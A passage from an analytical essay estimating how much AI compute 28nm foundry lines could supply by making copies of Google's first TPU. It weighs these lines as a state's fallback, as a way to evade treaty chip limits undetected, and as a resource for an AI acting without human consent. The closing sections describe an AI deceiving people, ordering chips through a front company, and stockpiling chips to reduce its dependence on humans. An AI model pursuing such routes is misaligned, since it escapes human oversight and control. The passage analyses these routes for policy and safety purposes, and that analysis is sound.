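| Peak 8-bit operations a second | 11,684 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 5.9 |
| Peak 16-bit operations a second | 2,921 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.0 |
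| Memory bandwidth | 4.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.3 |
| Memory | 1.1 TB | 0.08 TB | 14 |

The 16-bit figure is lower because the TPU runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed when both numbers being multiplied are 16 bits long, while the H100 runs at half. The figure also overstates the TPU's usefulness for training, because the TPU handles only whole numbers and most training needs floating-point. Google bought graphics processors (GPUs) for training.

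The TPU is rated at 0.82W per trillion 8-bit operations a second, 2.3 times the H100's 0.35W. The gap in chip power may be smaller in practice, because the TPU drew only about 40W when running one of Google's neural networks at 86 trillion operations a second. But the H100's 700W includes its fast memory, whereas the TPU's 75W is for the chip alone.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its grid of multipliers never waits for data. Jouppi and colleagues tested Google's TPU on six neural networks that represented 95% of the inference work in the company's data centres. The fastest ran at 86 trillion operations a second and the slowest at 2.8 trillion. The average was 21.4 trillion, or 23% of the peak. Across the six, the grid spent 43% of its cycles waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

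The H100 also falls short of its peak, so the 23% does not mean that a wafer provides only a quarter of the compute of six H100s. The comparison depends on how much work each chip can do with every byte it reads. The TPU has to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times to keep its grid busy, while the H100 needs to use each byte only about 300 times.

A chip can reuse weights by processing many requests in a batch. The networks that Google tested ran in batches of 8 to 200, which were too small for the TPU to reach its peak speed on most of them. Larger batches use more of the grid's capacity, but each user waits longer for a response.

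Language models are a hard case because they produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and a model that uses all its weights must read them all for each token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. It just fits in one H100, which can read all the weights 48 times a second and so produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The same model would need nine TPUs. If they worked one after another, which requires the least communication between them, reading all the weights would take 70 GB ÷ 34 GB/s = 2.1 seconds, so a user would get one token about every two seconds.

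The nine TPUs could work on nine users' tokens at once and together produce 4.4 tokens a second. A wafer supplies 14 such groups, which would produce 61 tokens a second, or about 1.3 times as many as the H100, but each user's text would appear about 100 times more slowly than on the H100.

Batching would help both chips. With very large batches, the wafer's advantage could in principle approach a factor of six. But a chatbot also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, and one user's record can't be reused for another. These records would use up the TPU's bandwidth and its 8 GiB of memory long before the batch was large enough to approach that limit.

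The original TPU was much better suited to the smaller networks of its time, which had between 5 million and 100 million weights. Large batches of offline work, such as sorting photographs, would also come closer to the figure of six because nobody needs an immediate answer.

### From a wafer to a fleet

The size of the fleet is the yield of one wafer multiplied by the number of suitable foundry wafers. China has capacity for 130,000 to 270,000 such wafers a month, and the world has capacity for 360,000 to 720,000. The table assumes that every line makes the same chip with the same yield.

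| Wafers a month | By 8-bit peak (million H100-equivalents a quarter) | By 16-bit peak | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 130,000 (China, low) | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 270,000 (China, high) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 360,000 (world, low) | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 720,000 (world, high) | 12.8 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

AI chip sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to about 8 to 9 million H100-equivalents, judging from Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that growth rate, a total of 20 million implies sales of just over 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 and about twice that in the third quarter of 2026.

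Two other figures support this estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's current TPUs in the third quarter. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia implies that Nvidia will average more than 5.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter in 2026. Together these exceed 7.5 million, not counting AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

Measured by peak 8-bit performance, 100,000 redirected wafers a month would therefore match about a fifth of world sales. China's suitable lines could match between a quarter and slightly more than half of world sales, and the high estimate for the world is about one and a half times those sales. Even China's low estimate is about ten times the average quarterly output of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026. Although 28nm technology dates from 2011, these quantities are too large to leave out of estimates of a country's potential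 compute.

The share of sales would shrink while engineers prepared the chip. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents a quarter in two years, when a new design might enter mass production. The output of 100,000 wafers would then equal 3% of sales, and China's high figure would equal 9%. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant.

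The comparison also overstates the usefulness of old chips because its unit measures only arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. New chips are evidently improving faster in memory and links between chips, the first TPU's main weaknesses, than in arithmetic.

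### Which assumptions matter most?

For a single wafer, the type of memory matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | H100-equivalents per wafer, 8-bit peak | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 defects per cm² | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 defects per cm² | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 defects per cm² | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Clock 50% faster | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Graphics memory | 5.9 | 7.0 |

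**Yield** could greatly lower the estimate at first. A defect density of 0.5 would be poor for an established 28nm line but plausible for a foundry making its first large chips. Designers can limit the damage by adding spare rows of multipliers, so that a die with one defect still works. If every die worked, the wafer would provide 8.2 H100-equivalents, so better yield could raise the estimate by at most about 40%.

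**Faster memory** could raise the bandwidth figure more than fivefold. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with GDDR5, a fast memory made for graphics cards, instead of the original's DDR3. Its bandwidth would be about 184 GB/s. The same six networks would run 3.9 times as fast on average, weighted by how much Google used each, or 3.2 times as fast after allowing for communication with the host computer. The extra connections would make the die about 10% larger, but Google could have saved as much space by shrinking an on-chip memory that turned out to be larger than necessary.

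With graphics memory, a wafer would be worth about seven H100s by memory bandwidth, slightly more than it would be worth by arithmetic throughput. Nvidia's K80 graphics card, from the same period as the original TPU, combined 28nm dies with GDDR5 graphics memory, so such a chip is possible. A government planning a 28nm AI chip today would do better to use graphics memory than to copy the TPU's original memory.

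**Design quality** depends far more on choosing the right kind of chip than on refining it. Google's engineers thought that with more time they could have made the TPU's clock 50% faster, but their model showed almost no gain in average speed because memory bandwidth limited most of the networks. A grid of multipliers four times as large would have made the chip slightly slower. Nvidia's K80 GPU shows how much compute the wrong kind of chip would lose. Each K80 die covers 561mm² and peaks at 2.8 trillion operations a second in Google's servers, with no faster 8-bit mode. A wafer would yield about 56 working dies, together providing less than a tenth of an H100's compute.

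For the whole fleet, however, the number of wafers diverted matters even more than the memory. SMIC's roughly 13,000 unused wafers a month would add only about 230,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, even if all of them could be used to make TPUs. The high estimate for China is 21 times as large, and reaching it would mean taking every suitable foundry wafer from other customers.

The uncertainties also compound. If China diverted 65,000 wafers a month, half the low estimate of its capacity, to the original TPU design, with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the chips would add 0.8 million H100-equivalents a quarter measured by peak 8-bit performance and under 0.2 million measured by memory bandwidth. With 270,000 wafers a month, 0.05 defects per square centimetre, a 50% faster clock and graphics memory, the figures would be 8.5 million and 6.7 million. The second case is closer to a technical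 ceiling than to a forecast.

### Memory chips, packages and electricity

Making 100,000 wafers a month would produce 12.7 million working TPUs, and each would need memory, a package, a circuit board and power.

At 8 GiB of memory each, the chips would need about 100 million GiB of DRAM a month. A common DRAM chip holds 2 GiB, so that is 51 million DRAM chips, or roughly 51,000 wafers a month if each wafer yields about 1,000 chips. SEMI's 2025 forecast puts world DRAM capacity at the equivalent of 2 million 300mm wafers a month, so the programme would use about 2.5% of it. That share would rise to between 3% and 7% if the programme used all of China's suitable lines, and could reach 18% if it used all of the world's.

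Ordinary or graphics memory would still be easier to find than the high-bandwidth memory that the H100 uses. Epoch AI names only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and calls it one of the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. CNAS (2026) also describes supplies as scarce. A 28nm processor with ordinary or graphics memory would avoid that shortage but add to demand for other DRAM.

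An ordinary packaging plant can handle the TPU, but the quantity is a problem because replacing one H100 takes about 21 TPUs, each with its own package, memory and connections. At the four TPUs per server that Google used, 12.7 million chips a month would fill about 3.2 million servers, so designers would have to attach many more chips to each host computer. The host could then become a bottleneck, because preparing work for just four TPUs already made Google's host draw 69% of its full power.

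The chips would also need a network. The TPU connects only to its host, which was enough when one chip could hold a whole neural network. If a language model were spread over nine or more chips, its intermediate results would have to pass through the hosts unless engineers added direct links between the chips. Those links would use die area and power that the estimate does not include.

Electricity is the hardest of these limits to get around. A year of production at 100,000 wafers a month would yield about 152 million chips with a combined rated power of 11.4 GW. Epoch AI finds that servers, networking and cooling typically raise an AI data centre's power draw to about twice the rated power of its chips, which brings the total to 23 GW. H100s with the same combined 8-bit peak performance would need 10 GW.

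Total power would be higher with Google's original servers. Each is rated at 861W for four TPUs, including 504W for the host. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* allows another 14% for cooling and other building overheads, so the year's production would need 37 GW. Attaching more TPUs to each host would reduce the total.

If data centres draw 71% of full power on average, the figure Epoch AI uses, the 23 GW would consume about 142 terawatt-hours a year. The original servers each drew a measured 384W when busy, so keeping all of them busy all year would consume a similar amount, 146 terawatt-hours.

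Epoch AI describes the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025 as "roughly tens of gigawatts". The chips made by redirecting 100,000 wafers a month for one year would need a substantial part of that capacity. A year's output from all of China's suitable lines would need 30 to 62 GW, and a year's output from all the world's suitable lines would need 82 to 165 GW. Foundries could well produce the chips faster than anyone could connect them to a grid.

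### A cost model from 2020

*AI Chips*, a 2020 study by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates what the same AI work would cost on chips made at nodes from 90nm to 5nm. It finds that the work is at least ten times as expensive and slow on older AI chips, mainly because of the electricity they use. Khan's shorter companion paper, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), puts the difference at a factor of at least ten over three years, the typical life of a chip. Khan counts 16nm and below as state of the art.

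The model starts with an imaginary 5nm chip of 610mm² and 90.7 billion transistors, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*. It then estimates what TSMC would charge for the same number of transistors at each node. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the results for the finer nodes:

| | 16/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
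| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

A 5nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12nm wafer but carries about six times as many of these chips, so the cost per chip falls by less than a third. Most of the tenfold advantage must come from the lower cost of running the chips.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells rival cost models, argues in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that the CSET model's wafer prices are wrong. He objects that the model applies the same ratio of capital to other costs at every node, although old equipment has long since paid for itself. The model also writes off about 25% of the remaining investment each year, while TSMC spreads the cost of equipment evenly over five years and of buildings over ten. He says the model's prices are too low at 90nm and too high at 5nm, though by less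 than an order of magnitude. Correcting them would make old nodes look even worse, so his criticism does not weaken the model's main conclusion.

The TPU estimate also suggests that electricity matters more than the price of silicon. At SMIC's price of about $1,650 a wafer, the silicon for one H100-equivalent of TPUs costs about $280. Running those chips for three years would take about 60,000 kilowatt-hours, including data-centre overheads. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $4,800, or 17 times as much as the silicon. An H100 would use about $2,100 of electricity over the same period.

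TSMC's prices support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $3,000 for a 28nm wafer and $16,000 for a 5nm wafer. A 5nm wafer fits 63 H100s. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 28 would have none, and Nvidia can sell some of the others by switching off the faulty parts. At these prices, the silicon for each H100 costs between $250, if all 63 are sold, and $570, if only the 28 are. The equivalent in 28nm TPUs costs about $510.

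CSET's model implies a far larger energy gap between old and new chips than the 2.3 times found here. This is probably because the model changes only the node and keeps the chip's design the same, whereas the TPU and the H100 have very different designs. The TPU does little except 8-bit arithmetic, while the H100 uses some of its transistors and power for training, scientific computing and other work. Google's simpler design therefore makes up for part of the disadvantage of 28nm.

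Comparing the first TPU with a newer specialised chip would restore much of the gap in power efficiency. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, each supplying about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If each draws around 1,000W, which Epoch AI gives as typical for an AI chip, they use 400W per H100-equivalent. The first TPU needs 1,600W, four times as much, for the same peak 8-bit performance.

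## Would this capacity serve as a fallback if advanced chips were cut off?

28nm lines would be a slow and power-hungry but workable fallback for a government that controls its own fabs. They could matter more to someone secretly breaking an international limit on AI chips, because some proposed limits are so low that a few hundred wafers might be enough to exceed them. They would be least useful to an AI system acting without human consent, since people run the fabs, the toolmakers and the power grids.

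| Who wants the compute | 28nm wafers needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A state denied advanced chips | Tens of thousands a month | Electricity, slow memory, lost chips for other products |
| A party evading a limit | Perhaps 80 to 800 in total | Keeping the design, the chips and the staff secret |
| An AI system without human consent | 80,000 to 110,000 a month to replace today's AI chips as they wear out | Dependence on people at every step |

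### A state denied advanced chips

China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019, but so far it has preferred other options to falling back on mature-node chips. Its fabs make finer chips with immersion machines instead, as CNAS (2025) describes, and in 2026 SMIC was piloting a 5nm process this way, according to AI Central. These chips perform far better than any 28nm chip could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, which would make it equivalent to about a dozen of Google's first TPUs.

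Chinese companies also get compute from abroad. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that they legally buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and get around export controls by renting computers in the cloud. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 on condition that the chips stayed in China, but the Chinese government told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. AI Central reports that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April 2026. Since the Chinese government can refuse H200s, it is not yet short enough of compute to take wafers from the country's carmakers.

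That could change if China's 7nm lines began to fail, for instance because foreign companies stopped servicing them. A 28nm line would probably last longer, but it uses immersion machines too, so it would only be a temporary fallback.

Electricity would be a smaller obstacle for a state than for a company. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips a quarter as efficient as the best can still compete at inference where power costs less than a quarter as much. The first TPU is about a quarter as efficient as Google's current ones. But a state that couldn't buy better chips wouldn't need to match competitors' electricity costs. It would only need to decide that the compute was worth the power and the cars and phones that would go unmade.

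The compute would be more useful for running existing models than for training new ones. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token would fill about 117 TPUs, nearly all the working chips from one wafer. If the chips worked one after another, reading the weights would take about a second per token with the original memory. With graphics memory, the model could produce almost six tokens a second for each user, not counting delays between chips. That is slow for a chatbot but good enough for sorting documents or writing code overnight.

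A state cut off from advanced chips could keep many AI services going with mature-node chips, but it would struggle to keep up with countries that still had advanced ones. It could have chips in about four months if it had prepared a tested design and finished masks in advance; otherwise it would wait around two years.

The fallback is weaker if a war or blockade around Taiwan cuts off the advanced chips. TSMC and UMC hold much of the world's 28nm foundry capacity, and although both run some fabs abroad, a good part of that capacity would be lost at the same time. The United States and its allies would then depend on lines elsewhere, many of which belong to companies that make only their own chips. These countries would probably do better to prioritize the advanced fabs that Intel and Samsung run outside Taiwan.

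### A party evading an international limit

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI development and enforce them by controlling chips. Many of their plans start with the most advanced chips. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human (2023)*, the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chipmaking negotiate the agreement. The hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* requires states to declare "cutting-edge" AI chips and the machines that make them. A 28nm processor would probably not count as cutting-edge.

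Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the fab to the data centre. They think this could prevent secret chip production for years, unless other ways of making chips become viable. One other way is to use mature fabs. The OECD counts 244 that can make mature logic, although many could not make a large AI processor.

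The most detailed draft treaty does cover 28nm. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define "advanced computer chips" as those made at 28nm or finer, and treat AI chips as a subset. Several of the draft's rules would therefore reach mature fabs:

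- An international body would monitor every plant "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. Read broadly, this includes any 28nm foundry with a logic process.
- Members could not sell 28nm-class chips or the equipment to make them to non-members without permission. Among themselves, they could trade freely in both unless they were for AI.
- A country that left would have to give up or disable its "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment". It would lose the lines that make 28nm chips for its cars and televisions as well as any AI chip plants.

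The draft's case that monitoring would be feasible assumes an industry with far fewer producers than mature-node chipmaking. According to its notes, most AI chips come from two or three TSMC plants at the 5nm node, only ASML makes EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The notes suggest monitoring memory, logic fabrication, packaging and EUV machines first. A 28nm processor with ordinary memory needs neither EUV machines nor high-bandwidth memory, and a dozen or more companies could make it. The legal text is broad enough to cover mature fabs, but inspecting them would cost far more than the notes imply.

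The definition also has a gap at 40nm. If AI chips must be made at 28nm or finer, a 40nm AI processor doesn't count as one, even in a large cluster. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend this, because they write in their notes that any cluster able to train or run AI above the size limit must be monitored. The treaty's technical body could also change the definition.

### How few wafers would it take?

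The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. About 150 of Google's first TPUs, slightly more than one wafer's worth, would exceed the 1,280 GB memory limit. Exceeding the limit on 8-bit computing power would take about 344 of them, or just under three wafers' worth.

A secret training run would take more. The draft bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The original TPU is a poor chip for training, so suppose the evader designs one that does 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Each multiplier would take about six times the area of an 8-bit one, which cuts a wafer's output to roughly 1,950 trillion operations a second. If the chips reached 20% of their peak for a year, one wafer would provide:

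1,950 trillion × 0.2 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations

About 80 wafers would therefore be enough. Their 10,000 or so chips would need around 1.5 megawatts (MW), including cooling. Training across so many small chips is hard, so 20% may be far too high. At 2%, the run would take 800 wafers and 15 MW. A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month could still make those 800 in less than a day.

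These figures are inferences from the 28nm estimates and do not come from the draft or its notes. They suggest that a regime that inspected only advanced fabs could miss enough compute for someone to break its rules. World capacity matters little here, because one fab would be enough to supply that compute.

### Would anyone notice?

Inspectors could look for AI chips inside mature fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* proposes visiting fabs to establish how many chips they make and of what kind, and sampling wafers midway through production. An AI processor would be easy to spot because it is a huge die with a large grid of identical multipliers, while most chips made in these fabs are a few square millimetres. But inspectors would have to sample the right wafers, and 80 wafers is a tiny fraction of a fab's monthly output. Records of mask orders might help more,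 since even a small run needs a complete set of masks.

Inspectors also have to know which buildings operate as one plant. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two linked SMIC fabs that do so, although US rules treat them separately. A declared 28nm fab could similarly hide part of the work of an advanced fab next to it.

The finished computer would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Old chips would make a data centre easier to find because they use more power. 10,000 H100-equivalents of first-generation TPUs would draw about 32 MW, compared with 14 MW for H100s. But the 1.5 MW in the example is a quarter of the 6 MW that Scher and Thiergart already consider too little to reveal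 a secret site.

People may be the best source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to them, and a secret 28nm chip would have neither. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which do not depend on the chip's node. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Foundry workers might know little, because they routinely make other companies' designs, but the chip's designers and the people who ran the training would know a great deal.

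An evader would probably try hiding existing AI chips first, because that is easier. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had bought about 40 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Hiding one chip in ten thousand would yield 4,000 H100-equivalents, with better memory and software than any 28nm design. Mature fabs become an important loophole only once inspectors have accounted for nearly all the existing chips.

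Countries outside an agreement are a smaller worry. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. An outsider with a 28nm fab could replace some of those chips. But most of the suitable production lines are in countries that would have to join, and the draft agreement would restrict an outsider's supply of new 28nm tools.

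Mature fabs matter more to plans that would destroy the advanced chip industry. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, proposes this in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He concedes that governments might need to target a wider range of chip technology, and that this gets harder as the technology gets older. He also argues that consumers would lose little if AI hardware went back a decade. That would return chipmaking to roughly 16/14nm and leave every 28nm line in place.

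Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments removed the existing AI chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. If they left the mature fabs in place, a country could have new AI chips in about two years, or in months if it had kept a design and masks. The chips would be poor, but other governments would have much less time to intervene.

### An AI system acting without human consent

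Some people who worry about AI taking control from humans are reassured by AI's dependence on the chip supply chain. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* gives the basic argument. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) AI systems need electricity from grids that people run and repair. Their chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step relies on a few key companies, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would therefore lose the electricity and replacement chips it needs to keep running.

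The blog post *Silicon Leash* estimates that dependence will last 10 to 20 years or more, citing ASML's EUV monopoly, fabs that cost $20–40 billion and unwritten know-how.

An AI that could do without EUV, TSMC and high-bandwidth memory would avoid the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, and it might be able to fall back on 28nm lines in China, Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States. Neither essay makes this argument, which is an inference from the capacity figures. Its strength depends on how many fabs are suitable and how independent they are.

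The 244 fabs in the OECD's count are not interchangeable, and only some of them would be useful as a fallback. The world's suitable foundry lines can process 360,000 to 720,000 wafers a month, equivalent to 17 to 34 mature logic fabs of average size. A handful of companies own most of these lines. This is still a much wider base than the two or three plants that make most AI chips today.

Mature fabs also depend on outside suppliers. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that ASML ships 90% of immersion lithography machines, and that a modern logic chip depends on hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries. Mature fabs buy from many of the same suppliers. They need very pure wafers, gases and light-sensitive coatings, as well as constant servicing, and nothing suggests that a 28nm line could run for five years without them.

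The production needed is also large. Replacing 40 million H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic, with TPU-like chips over five to seven years would take about 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Most suitable production lines are busy, so diverting that many wafers would take chips from carmakers and many other customers. They would notice very quickly, and governments would ask where the wafers were going.

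These obstacles depend on the scenario. If everyone were dead, as in the essay from AI Impacts, no customers would complain, but nobody would run the fabs. If the AI worked through living people, it could have staff, but it would also face angry customers, inspectors and utilities. It could avoid most of these problems if it needed far less compute. An order for a few hundred wafers would be as hard to notice as one from a treaty evader, and a foundry will normally make chips for any customer with a design and enough money.

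### Could an AI get around these obstacles?

An AI might persuade or deceive the people it needed. AI Impacts accepts this possibility, but thinks it would be much harder to win over everyone with the relevant skills worldwide than a small chosen group. For small orders, the AI would not need everyone. It could pay a design firm and a foundry through an ordinary-looking company, and most of the workers would have no reason to suspect anything. Some people might also help knowingly, for money or because they agreed with its aims. But an AI with money and human helpers could rent modern GPUs right away, so it would have little reason to wait two years for 28nm chips. Mature fabs would help it mainly if cloud companies and governments had blocked its access to better chips.

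Automation could eventually remove the need for staff. AI Impacts argues that even robots with hands as good as ours would have to learn each skill, and that an AI would need to test the whole production chain before relying on it. People would find it easier to notice an AI practising chipmaking than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. New fabs are also slow to build. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a cutting-edge fab takes two to four years and $10–25 billion to build, and needs hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. 28nm fabs are simpler and many already exist, so an AI could sensibly start with those, but it would still have to automate the suppliers, the repairs and the power stations.

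Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that highly capable AI might eventually open up new ways to make chips that monitoring today's supply chain would not stop. If that happened, the concentration of advanced chipmaking would offer little protection, whether or not the old fabs survived.

The large stock of existing chips is a stronger objection to the supply-chain argument, because an AI that already controlled data centres would not need a fab for years. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, AI chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's previous generation. As chips failed, the AI could drop some of its work and continue the rest. However, it would need electricity and repairs from the first day, which mature fabs don't supply.

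A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay agrees that an AI would need people for at least some time, but argues that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile chips and parts, keep some people alive and cooperative, and automate one step at a time. 28nm lines could then shorten how long the AI depended on people by giving it an easier process to learn before its newer chips wore out.

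The supply chain is also only a deterrent. AI Impacts points out that it deters an AI that has long-term goals and wants to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power, but if it did attack, the prospect of running out of chips would not stop it.
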